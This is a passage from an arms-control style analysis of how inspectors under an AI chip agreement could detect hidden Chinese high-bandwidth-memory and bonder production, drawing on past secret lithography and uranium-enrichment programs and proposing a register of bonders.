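Huawei plans to present a memory design with twice the density of data pins of the HBM its Korean rivals mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Its paper, due at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027, describes five layers joined by wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding, according to Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026). If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 59% of five-layer stacks would have no bad die, compared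 with 43% of eight-layer stacks. A state willing to use shorter stacks could therefore get useful memory from wafer-to-wafer bonders, so a monitor should not dismiss those machines because the standard HBM design calls for die-to-wafer bonders.

The method resembles the one in XMC's 2024 tender. In July 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that Huawei and XMC were developing HBM together, which Huawei denied, calling it a rumour. The resemblance makes the report somewhat more believable, but other companies in China can also bond wafers, including XMC's parent YMTC. A conference paper doesn't show that anyone is making the memory in quantity.

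### CXMT in late 2026

News reports on CXMT's HBM in 2026 seem to contradict one another, largely because they concern two generations of memory and use "production" loosely.

CXMT missed its first target, HBM3. Mujtaba, in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, relays a Korean report that the memory was due to launch in the first half of 2026 but was still in testing afterwards. CXMT had ordered only enough supplies for samples, and an industry source thought mass production that year unlikely. The small orders are good evidence of the delay because a factory cannot produce in volume without materials. In June Wang and colleagues judged that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-die HBM3 stacks reliably, and thought it might go straight to HBM3E.

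CXMT then seems to have moved on to HBM3E. On August 31, *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities. Two months later, *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 2026) cited sources who said CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and that limited production was still up to two months away. The reports can both be true if the August output consisted of samples.

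One of the Reuters sources said that in testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3, which is less advanced. Customers had received two versions, a standard design and one with changes meant to improve yield, so CXMT was apparently still modifying the product shortly before production. In late November, Downing reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. As of early December, CXMT most likely has working samples of HBM3E and is at or near the start of limited production.

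Even limited production could matter under an agreement. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and would reach nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. They model yields of 35% for the dies and 70% for stacking, or about 25% overall. With 500 dies per wafer and eight dies per stack, 5,000 wafers a month would produce about 78,000 good stacks a month, enough for 117,000 AI chips a year. Production from 30,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 700,000 chips a year.

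These figures are hard to reconcile with reports that CXMT was only sending samples. The wafer estimates may be too high, or CXMT may have used many of the wafers for development and discarded the chips made from them. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 processors raises the same problem. If most of CXMT's output came in November and December, it could hardly have supplied much of the memory for those processors during 2026. A teardown of the 950DT would help, but counting the wafers that enter CXMT's HBM line would settle the matter sooner.

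### Why a teardown comes too late

A Chinese-made memory stack in an AI processor would nearly prove that a stacking line exists, but it could be found only after the line was working. The manufacturer must first test the memory, mount it beside a processor, install the processor in a server and sell the server, and an outside laboratory must then obtain a sample. Suppose testing and mounting take two months, installation and sale take two more, and the laboratory needs four months to obtain and analyse the sample. By then, a line that makes memory for 100,000 AI chips a year would have produced enough for about 67,000.

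The delay could be far longer if the state kept the processors for itself. Huawei sold the 910C to many customers, so TechInsights could obtain several. If a state put all its processors in a few guarded data centres, outsiders could take one apart only if somebody smuggled it out or the agreement let inspectors take samples.

A teardown would also be weak evidence of *hidden* capacity in a country with a declared HBM industry. If CXMT ran a declared line and the state ran a secret one with the same dies and bonders, their stacks would look alike. Inspectors could detect the secret line only if the declared line marked every stack with a serial number, or if they counted the processors in use and found that these held more stacks than the declared line could have made.

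Even a late result can help inspectors find the line. If a stack contained CXMT dies joined by hybrid bonding while CXMT's declared line used only bumps, inspectors would know to look for hybrid bonders, trace the missing dies from CXMT's factory and ask which packaging companies had received them.

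## Secret toolmaking programs that came to light later

A teardown comes too late, so a monitor has to recognise hidden work from weaker evidence. Five earlier programs, which outsiders took between three and seventeen years to recognise, give some idea of how long that takes. Two are recent Chinese efforts to build lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers with light. The other three enriched uranium in Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

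### China's extreme-ultraviolet prototype

The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only ASML sells the machines, for around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), Chinese scientists finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, where it fills nearly an entire factory floor. By December 2025 it was generating EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

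Much of the surrounding effort was already public. In 2019 China began a recruitment drive for chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan. In March 2025 a state optics institute in Changchun advertised uncapped salaries for lithography researchers. Lin Nan, who had worked on light sources at ASML, led a team at a Shanghai institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Older ASML lithography machines were on sale at Chinese online auctions as late as October 2025.

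| Subject | What outsiders could find | What insiders revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recruitment calls, and Lin's move from ASML to a Chinese institute | Former ASML engineers working under false names |
| Technology | Patents and a paper on light sources | A light source working inside a complete machine |
| Parts | Auctions of older ASML machines | Parts salvaged from such machines, and restricted components from Nikon and Canon |
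| Site | Rumours of a machine at a factory in Dongguan | The Shenzhen laboratory |
| Progress | Laboratory measurements | A prototype finished in early 2025, with chips planned for 2028 |

Public evidence showed that China was working on EUV but gave a poor idea of how far the work had got. According to Asia Times, Lin's team published a paper in March 2025 on an experiment that turned 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light. The commercial standard is 5.5%. An analyst who read the paper that spring could reasonably have concluded that China was still doing laboratory experiments, although a complete prototype was already running elsewhere. No public evidence connects Lin with the Shenzhen site.

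In March 2025 some Chinese media reported that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen, with optics from the Changchun institute. Reuters' sources later confirmed Huawei's coordinating role and the institute's work on the optics, but they placed the machine in Shenzhen. Few outsiders had reason to believe these reports at the time. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, false reports about Chinese chip progress are common, partly because of translation errors and propaganda. In April, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

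Even a rumour with a one-in-ten chance of being true can justify checks that take little time or money. For example, a monitor could have compared satellite images of the factories in Dongguan or asked ASML which of its retired engineers had moved to southern China. European privacy laws limit how closely ASML can track former staff, so it might have had little to report. Still, either check might have led towards the laboratory months earlier.

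Reuters published its report nine to eleven months after the prototype was finished and about six years after the recruitment drive began, but by the project's own targets, working chips were still two to five years away. So a government that only wanted to respond before the machine made chips still had time, even though outsiders had missed the prototype's completion.

Official confirmation came later and was vague. A commentary in the state-aligned Global Times criticised the Reuters report without denying that the laboratory existed. According to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable.

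That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, also unveiled an EUV light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* put its output at 15 watts, about 2.5% of the nearly 600 watts that ASML can deliver. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, experts interviewed by Jo (2026) suggested that China publicises such prototypes to weaken support for export controls, justify state spending and attract more money. A public prototype may therefore be a poor guide to what a secret laboratory can do.

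### Aishengna

Immersion lithography is an older technique that uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers can still make fairly advanced chips with it by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. On July 27, 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion machines, but did not name the company. The next day, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one unnamed source.

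Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023, about 35 months before Reuters named it, with registered capital of 7 billion yuan. The company had no website and had published nothing about its operations. Its work predated the company, because Aishengna had absorbed teams from the Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's established lithography company.

Anyone could find Aishengna in the company register. Its registered capital was nearly seven times the maximum that Piotech's bonder subsidiary sought to raise in 2025, but registered capital is an amount that shareholders promise to pay in, sometimes over several years. The name "Electronic Technology Group" doesn't indicate any link to lithography, and large state-owned companies with vague names are common in Shanghai.

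Corporate and recruitment records became useful once someone knew where to look. Potkin reports that they put Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same Shanghai address, which supports the source's account of a connection. A shared address is weak evidence on its own because many unrelated companies may use one building. It is stronger here because both companies were recruiting and a source had already said one had absorbed staff from the other.

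In September 2025, TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng. A week later, Ma's *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (2025) repeated the report on the website of the state newspaper China Daily. If Yuliangsheng and Aishengna already shared an address then, a monitor who searched that address for companies with state owners and large registered capital might have found Aishengna ten months before Reuters named it. A similar method worked in Pakistan, where the search was for unfamiliar customers of known suppliers.

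Investors who tried to identify the company from The Information's description got it wrong, or at best half right. Huxiu's *国产浸没式DUV光刻机开始制造，ASML股价大跌8.4%，张江高科涨停* (2026) describes how they took "Shanghai" and "state-backed" to mean SMEE and bought shares in Zhangjiang Hi-Tech, which owns 10.779% of SMEE. SMEE was an obvious guess. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls it China's leading lithography supplier, and SMEE had shown an immersion machine, the SSA800, at SEMICON China in March 2026, according to 배 (2026), in *[중국판 ASML 프로젝트] ②'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부*.

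ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days, reducing its market value by more than €60 billion, Euronext reports. The SMIC trial had been public since the previous September, so investors could already have known about the Chinese immersion program. They were probably surprised that a machine had moved from testing to manufacture.

"Mass production" was a generous description, since the company planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML sold 131 immersion machines in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the first machines were going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for validation on their production lines. Validation is the fourth stage on the seven-stage scale used for bonders, so Reuters identified Aishengna before its machines were known to be producing chips in volume.

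Later reports disagree about how far production has got:

- DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. Two days earlier, Potkin had described deliveries as expected later in the year.
- Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative*, relaying the Financial Times, gives Yuliangsheng's target as twelve DUV machines by the end of 2026. The figure may cover different machines from Aishengna's five, or a more ambitious plan for the same ones.

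The Financial Times also reported in September that Huawei was investing in lithography suppliers and helping them place their machines in Chinese factories (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). The main machine has projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both accounts are right, the lenses probably came out of ASML machines. Zeiss or ASML might be able to trace them, but only if an inspector could get close enough to read a serial number.

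### Three enrichment programs

Uranium enrichment is a useful comparison because no supplier would openly sell a state the machines for a weapons program, so the state had to build or secretly acquire them. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually to 3–5% for power reactors and to around 90% for weapons.

**Iraq** began a secret uranium enrichment program in 1982, the year after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend a beam of uranium ions so lighter and heavier isotopes land in different collectors. The United States had used the method in the Second World War, then largely abandoned it as inefficient and published much of the design. Exporting countries gave little attention to the equipment's components, and Iraq made many of them itself.

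By 1990 Western officials and journalists had noticed Iraq buying special steel and hiring German engineers for a centrifuge program. This was real evidence of enrichment, but they missed a larger program using a different method, on which Iraq had made the most progress. Analysts who watch only for hybrid bonders could similarly miss work on other packaging equipment that is further along.

The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) records that the coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when it started bombing in January 1991. Inspectors later found more than 20. They recognised Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment program that June, after a defector had described it and they had photographed trucks carrying its equipment away from a military site. Iraq admitted the program in July. It had been running eight of a planned 90 separators at its Tarmiya plant and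 had enriched far too little uranium for a weapon. Iraq might have finished the plant undetected if its defeat in Kuwait had not let the inspectors in.

**Iran** decided to develop centrifuges in 1985. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall, and a plant connects thousands of them. In 1987 Iran bought drawings and parts from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold his country's enrichment technology. Western intelligence services noticed suspicious Iranian purchases in the early 1990s, including some through a university, but the purchases did not reveal a plant.

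In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz, which the group described as a fuel factory. That December a Washington think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security, used satellite images to identify it as a probable centrifuge plant. American intelligence had reportedly been watching the site, so governments may have recognised it before the public did.

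When the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in February 2003, Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 centrifuges planned for a pilot plant. It was also building underground halls for more than 50,000. Iran first enriched uranium to reactor grade at Natanz in April 2006, 44 months after the opposition group's announcement, partly because it suspended enrichment work during negotiations with European governments. Still, other governments recognized Natanz early enough to respond before the plant was producing.

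**North Korea** gave outsiders much less time, even though they had suspected it for longer. American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment program in October 2002. The following year, authorities stopped a ship carrying 22 tonnes of German aluminium tubes suitable for centrifuge casings. By 2007, American intelligence had high confidence that North Korea had bought centrifuge materials, but only moderate confidence that the program was continuing.

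In November 2010 North Korea invited the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker and two colleagues into a new enrichment hall at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. Their hosts told them it had 2,000 centrifuges. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) estimated that, if reconfigured, such a plant could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two weapons. The hosts said construction began in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled international inspectors. Hecker doubted that anyone could have built the plant from scratch in 19 months, so North Korea had probably developed and tested the machines at another site.

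The building was in a complex that satellites had photographed for years. Outsiders could see its new blue roof, but they did not know what was underneath.

Iraq also shows that procurement signs can mislead. In 2001 officials intercepted aluminium tubes bound for Iraq. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges, but centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought rockets were a more likely use. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The tubes for North Korea were the same kind of sign, but North Korea did have an active centrifuge program.

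### Kemp's argument that states can build centrifuges alone

Iraq, Iran and North Korea all bought foreign parts, materials or designs, which suggests that a monitor should watch purchases. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp doubts that this will keep working. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviews centrifuge development in twenty countries and previously secret American studies, and argues that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls can stop. The design is slow by modern standards, but a state can compensate by building more machines. A centrifuge plant also needs little space and electricity, so it is hard to find if the state has avoided suspicious imports.

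One reply is that states have usually chosen to buy even when they could perhaps have built everything. Buying can save years of mistakes. Iran had foreign drawings and parts in 1987, and it still took 19 years to reach reactor-grade enrichment at Natanz. Libya bought centrifuge parts from the Khan network and gave up its program in 2003 without getting a plant to work. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that many newer nuclear programs have stalled because political leaders interfered with their scientists. On this view, a state may have the technical ability that Kemp describes and still turn to foreign suppliers, which leaves evidence.

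One weakness of the reply is that it draws on programs outsiders found, several of them partly through purchases. A state that made everything at home would be less likely to appear among them. North Korea may have moved toward making more of its own equipment. Kemp and the analyst Joshua Pollack argued in 2013, from North Korean technical publications and state media, that the country had learned to make important centrifuge parts itself. Import monitoring can work, as past purchases show, but those cases can't establish how often it fails.

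Kemp's point about old designs applies well to bonders because, by the earlier estimate, a hidden line could run on about 15 first-generation machines. China also has firms that make precision stages, one of the hardest parts of a bonder to make. According to 배, U-Precision is a leading Chinese supplier of the stages that position wafers in lithography machines, though its role in Aishengna's machine is unconfirmed.

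The argument is weaker for a whole packaging line. A centrifuge plant starts from uranium gas, which a state can make in a fairly simple chemical factory, whereas a packaging line needs DRAM dies from an advanced memory factory. China has such factories, but most states don't. A state without one could build excellent bonders and still depend on another country for memory chips.

### How long recognition took

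The table compares the five programs. "Recognition" means the date when public evidence identified the program or plant clearly enough for other governments to act on it. Intelligence services may have known earlier. The starting dates are approximate, and Aishengna's is the date it was registered, not when engineering began.

| Program | Start | First public sign | Recognition | Delay from start | Capacity at recognition |
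|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese EUV prototype | 2019 | Recruitment drive, then patents and rumours by March 2025 | December 2025 | About 6 years | Prototype made light but no chips |
| Aishengna | August 2023 | Company registration in August 2023 | July 2026 | 35 months | First few machines built or under construction |
| Iraq's electromagnetic program | 1982 | Signs of a separate centrifuge program by 1990 | June–July 1991 | 9 years | 8 of 90 separators had run |
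| Iran's Natanz plant | 1985, for the centrifuge program | Suspicious purchases in the early 1990s | August–December 2002 | 17 years | Over 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant, not yet enriching |
| North Korea's Yongbyon plant | 1990s, probably | American accusation in October 2002 | November 2010 | More than 10 years | About 2,000 centrifuges, by the hosts' account |

The delay between a program's start and outsiders recognising it is a poor measure of how much warning they had. Iran's program has the longest delay in the table, but governments had more than three years to respond before Natanz enriched uranium to reactor grade. North Korea's plant was already finished when Hecker saw it. The amount of warning depended on how quickly each program was moving and how much work remained when outsiders recognised it.

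The decisive evidence usually came from people. Insiders described the EUV laboratory, and another source named Aishengna. A defector helped expose Iraq's separators. The Iranian opposition group claimed to have sources inside the country, though some analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave it the information. North Korea's government revealed its own plant. In most cases, patents, purchases and company records had pointed to a program or a possible participant, but had not established both where the work was being done and how far it had progressed.

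Public records were more useful for checking claims than for discovering the programs. Satellite images helped correct the opposition group's description of Natanz, and the shared address made the account of Aishengna more believable. A monitor who already had these records could confirm a tip in days, while one who started collecting them after the tip might need months, giving the state time to move the equipment.

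### Why bonders would probably be harder to detect

A bonder program could be much smaller than any of these. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and costs roughly 90 to 200 times as much as a thermocompression bonder. Reuters describes an EUV effort with thousands of engineers across many companies and institutes. A team building a few dozen bonders for one state customer might need a hundred people.

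Fewer people means fewer possible leaks. Suppose each person on a program has a 0.1% chance per year of telling an outsider about it, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

*P(leak) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ*

The calculated chance of a leak within a year is 95% for a program of 3,000 people and about 10% for one of 100. Over three years, the smaller program's chance rises to 26%. Real leaks are not independent, and one unhappy manager can reveal more than a hundred junior engineers could. But if insiders provide the decisive evidence, a small bonder program would probably stay hidden longer than a large lithography program.

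Commercial sales make the comparison less one-sided. An engineer who builds a good bonder in China can now sell it openly, and Naura's became public through a product launch, without a defector or secret source. But the same open market would give a hidden line excellent cover, because a bonder in a Chinese packaging plant has many innocent explanations. No Chinese company could explain a working EUV machine as a purchase from ASML, which has never sold one in China.

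A detection delay that is tolerable for lithography could be too long for bonders. Piotech Jianke's first bonder was in validation about 31 months after the company was founded, so a monitor who took 35 months to identify the company would have missed the start of validation. Nuohe Jianwei had repeat orders 18 months after registering because it had bought an existing bonder business. An unlisted state firm that absorbed experienced teams, as Aishengna did, could move just as quickly.

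A handful of bonders could matter more than a handful of immersion tools. JP Morgan's analysts dismissed a few immersion tools as very different from tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, and five machines are less than 4% of what ASML sold in a year. Five good bonders could be enough for a whole hidden line. The line would still need customer validation and the rest of the packaging equipment, which could leave some time for an inspection.

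### The programs missing from the table

The table omits programs that outsiders have not discovered, so it makes recognition look faster than it is. Suppose ten programs started twelve years ago. Five came to light after 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 years, and the other five are still secret. The average delay among the known programs is 7 years, but the median for all ten is more than 11. Nobody can properly correct the figures, because the number of secret toolmaking programs is unknown.

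The record may also be skewed in the other direction. Intelligence services sometimes find a program early and stop it quietly, by blocking a shipment or pressing the government in private. Such cases would show that recognition can be quick, but they may never become public. Journalists and historians prefer dramatic discoveries, so a small program that engineers abandoned after a year is unlikely to get much attention.

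The table covers only five programs, all chosen because people eventually learned about them, so it can't provide a reliable average delay for bonders. It does make a long delay plausible even when some evidence is public. A monitoring plan that works only if it identifies a new bonder maker within a year of its founding requires recognition almost three times as fast as for Aishengna, which had the shortest delay in the table.

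## What a state under an agreement could hide, and what declarations would add

Much of the evidence about China's bonders exists because Chinese toolmakers want customers and investors. An agreement that limited AI chips would give the government a reason to hide some of this work. For example, a toolmaker might keep exhibiting a bonder for processors while a separate team built machines for an undeclared memory line.

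### Which signs a state could suppress

| Sign | How the state could suppress it | Cost to the program | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State investment and filings | Fund an unlisted firm from an existing budget | Low | Only if a listed company gave up its bonder business |
| Patents | Classify them or stop filing | Low | Yes, but about 18 months late |
| Recruitment | Transfer engineers or approach them privately | Moderate, because there are fewer engineers to choose from | Former colleagues might, within weeks |
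| Component imports | Stockpile, buy through distributors or use Chinese parts | Moderate, if Chinese parts are less precise | Foreign suppliers would see orders fall without knowing why |
| Trade-fair exhibits | Stay away | Low, if the state is the customer | Yes, though companies skip fairs for many reasons |
| Tenders | Buy directly from the toolmaker | Low | Hardly, since many purchases never reach a portal |
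| Deliveries and customer tests | Deliver to a single secret customer | High, because faults take longer to find | Hardly, since toolmakers rarely name customers |
| New buildings | Install the line in an existing plant | Low | Probably not |
| Finished memory | Keep the processors in guarded data centres | Moderate, because nobody else can use them | Not if the processors had never been on sale |

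Most of the early signs are easy to hide. The main drawback of secrecy is slower development, because a bonder improves when chipmakers use it every day and report its faults. A secret toolmaker with one customer would find those faults more slowly than Naura can.

A state could also order its whole chip-equipment industry to stop publishing patents and exhibiting at trade shows. A monitor could ask why if only one toolmaker stopped, but if Beijing ordered every company to stop, the monitor would notice the change without learning which company had something to hide. Honest companies would lose investors and foreign customers, so this would be an expensive way to hide a few dozen machines.

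### Foreign access to Chinese records

A state could more easily keep the records but close them to foreigners. In 2023 Chinese authorities restricted overseas access to the company database Qichacha, the financial database Wind and the academic database CNKI, according to Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023). Another company database, Tianyancha, was available only to users with a mainland internet address. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) traces the restrictions to September 2022, when regulators began enforcing rules that require a review of major data exports.

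The restrictions affected several kinds of record that a monitor would use:

- **Ownership.** Wind blocked some offshore users from seeing a company's shareholders and who ultimately controls it, Reuters reported.
- **Patents and tenders.** investingLive's *Access to China economic & financial databases at Wind Information* (2023) relays a Wall Street Journal report that authorities had limited or cut off overseas access to databases of patents and procurement documents.
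- **Research.** From April 1, 2023, CNKI limited overseas subscribers' access to dissertations and conference papers, according to Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023). CNKI holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly publications that appear in China, as Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* notes.

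The restrictions were partial. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that more than ten overseas users of Wind had told Bloomberg they could still see everything except the company registry. Access may have changed since 2023.

Losing access to the company registry would hurt a monitor most, because searching its records for state-owned companies at a shared address might have found the lithography firm Aishengna months early. A monitor could ask someone on the mainland to run the search, but that person could be taking a serious risk. Axios reports that authorities had also cracked down on foreign due-diligence firms and expanded the anti-espionage law.

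The restrictions covered every industry, so they were not evidence of a hidden chip program. An agreement could make future restrictions more informative. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how American and Soviet negotiators banned interference with each other's satellites and, in the START I treaty, most concealment of missile-test data. A similar clause could require each party to keep its company register, patents and chip-equipment tenders open to the others, so that closing them would be a violation whatever the motive.

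### A secret program or a few diverted machines

A state that wanted hidden bonders could run a wholly secret program with its own engineers, workshop and test line. It could also let Naura, Piotech Jianke and their competitors build an open civilian industry, then take a few machines from it.

If the state's industry made 200 bonders a year, a hidden line that needed five good machines would take 2.5% of one year's output. A line that needed 44 poor machines instead would take only about 7% of three years' output. The toolmaker could record the diverted machines as scrapped, used for spare parts or never finished.

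Patents, job advertisements, trade-fair exhibits and component imports are almost no help in detecting diversion, because the industry would generate them whether or not any machines were diverted. A toolmaker that built 205 machines instead of 200 would need 2.5% more parts, less than it might reasonably keep as spares. A thriving open industry might even be slight evidence against a separate secret program, since the state would have less need for one.

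Diversion also gives the state better machines, because paying customers have already found many of the faults and the toolmaker has spare parts and trained service engineers. However, the toolmaker's ordinary company records include a diverted machine's parts, test results and serial number, which may contradict a later claim that the machine never existed. A secret program has no such records, but it has to develop the bonder without outside customers.

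For China, diversion looks like the easier choice because the industry already exists. The state might not need to move a bonder, because it could run a declared line at night and remove the finished stacks. Inspectors who counted only machines would miss this.

### How hard a covert supply chain would be

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart judge that it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain covertly. They think international rules combined with whistleblower programs may be enough to detect one. They also suggest registering important production sites, tracking components, and checking that the relevant experts, by their estimate hundreds to thousands of people, are not working on secret national projects.

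Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that a factory capable of making frontier AI chips is too big and complex to build in secret today, but that smaller covert factories become feasible as the computing needed for a violation falls. They therefore recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

Their confidence rests on concentrated supply, such as only three firms making HBM. The notes on If Anyone Builds It also start from this concentration and describe the supply chain as "hard to clandestinely replicate". The three firms still make nearly all HBM, but CXMT was close to limited production of HBM3E by late 2026, and Huawei was shipping memory of undisclosed origin.

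Chinese toolmakers and their customers all answer to Beijing, whereas SK hynix and ASMPT answer to different governments and could expose each other's false declarations. This difference matters more than the number of producers, since a fourth or fifth would not make inspection much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

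They could also be right about factories and still miss a packaging line, because a hidden line could get its dies from a declared DRAM factory. Scher and Thiergart argue that a complete covert supply chain would involve thousands of people, but their argument has a similar limit, because China would be adding one hidden room to a supply chain it already has.

Even one missing bonder would matter under an agreement as strict as the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. One of the slow bonders in the earlier estimate could stack memory for about 2,300 AI chips a year. If each chip had only a quarter of an H100's speed, together they would have about 36 times the computing power allowed without monitoring. The state would still have to obtain and hide the processors.

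Inspectors could trace the first 20 Chinese bonders in a few visits. Once several hundred were in use without a common register, inspectors would have to rely on the owners to say where the machines were. This is a reason to start tracking bonders before the threshold falls.

### What existing proposals require

The draft by Scher and colleagues, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, is unusually explicit about packaging. Its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment includes advanced-packaging tools, although an annex would have to supply the full list. The article on chip production provides for monitoring from fabrication onwards, including the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and for halting AI chip production at any site that inspectors cannot track.

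Under the same article, each equipment transfer, even within one country, would need the consent of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Naura would therefore need American approval to sell CXMT a bonder, a far stronger control than any in force today.

The rule may have a gap, because a state group that built a bonder for its own use might claim that it had transferred nothing. The article also covers "key inputs" to chip production, which could include toolmakers, but it leaves the monitoring methods to an annex. The council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so on a plain reading China could veto an inspection of a Chinese factory. The United States would then have to rely on its own intelligence, which the draft allows it to keep collecting.

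*If Anyone Builds It* suggests banning new AI chips altogether if monitoring chip production proves infeasible. A ban would make diversion much harder to disguise, because an HBM line would have few innocent explanations. But it would also end all permitted uses of new chips, and inspectors would still have to visit factories.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology in or around AI chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. In one of the technical layers, inspectors trace random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction to find undeclared clusters. This would work well for chips from declared factories, but chips from a hidden line would never enter the sample. The people-based layers could still reveal such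 a line.

Equipment gets less attention in most proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends restricting critical machines and materials, but its examples are EUV lithography machines and silicon wafers. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include inspections of chip factories and two include export controls on factory equipment.

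### A register of bonders

A useful declaration would begin with each toolmaker listing its assembly sites and reporting the serial number, model, completion date and destination of every bonder. Buyers would separately report the same machines, and both would report repairs, resales and scrapping.

Baker points out that declarations would be useful even if the toolmaker and buyer agreed to lie, because detailed lies are easier to disprove and sometimes contradict each other. For example, Syria told nuclear inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms. But the shipping documents indicated that the barite was for filtering acid, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that inspectors concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

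Checking a register of bonders would be quick because there are so few. If it listed 200 machines and five were missing from their recorded sites, inspectors who checked 50 at random would discover at least one missing machine 77% of the time. If 44 were missing, checking ten would reveal at least one 92% of the time. Inspectors could also visit all 200 each year. They would need seals or other marks that are hard to copy, since a factory could put a missing bonder's serial plate on an old machine.

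Random checks cannot find a machine that nobody registered. To find one, inspectors would have to count bonders as they leave the toolmaker. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar at three current or former missile assembly plants. Baker describes teams of 30 monitors who lived near the plants, watched the perimeter and checked anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile.

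Bonders are smaller than missiles and easier to mistake for other products. Naura also ships etching, deposition and cleaning machines, so inspectors would have to open many crates unless the agreement required Naura to assemble bonders in a separate building. A toolmaker could also ship a bonder in pieces, so the register should cover bond heads and precision stages, including those from Chinese suppliers. Sales reports from foreign component makers would provide an independent check for as long as Chinese toolmakers bought foreign parts.

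The hardest part would be the opening inventory, since machines built before the agreement would have no verified history. Foreign suppliers could provide records of their past sales. For Chinese machines, inspectors could compare the declared number with the toolmakers' audited revenue from before the agreement. They might notice if 44 machines were missing, but differences in price could hide five.

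### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors already receive declarations about toolmaking. Their older system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq's program, in particular, persuaded governments to strengthen the system, which led to the Additional Protocol. Its standard text is the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997).

Under the protocol, a state describes the scale of operations at each place that does certain kinds of manufacturing. The list in *1998 Protocol Addl to Safeguards Agreement Annexes* (1998) begins with assembling gas centrifuges and making rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin inside the centrifuges. A state has to declare this work even if the factory never handles uranium. This entry is a good model for bonders because it covers both the finished machine and a part that is hard to make.

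Several of its rules would be too weak for bonders, however:

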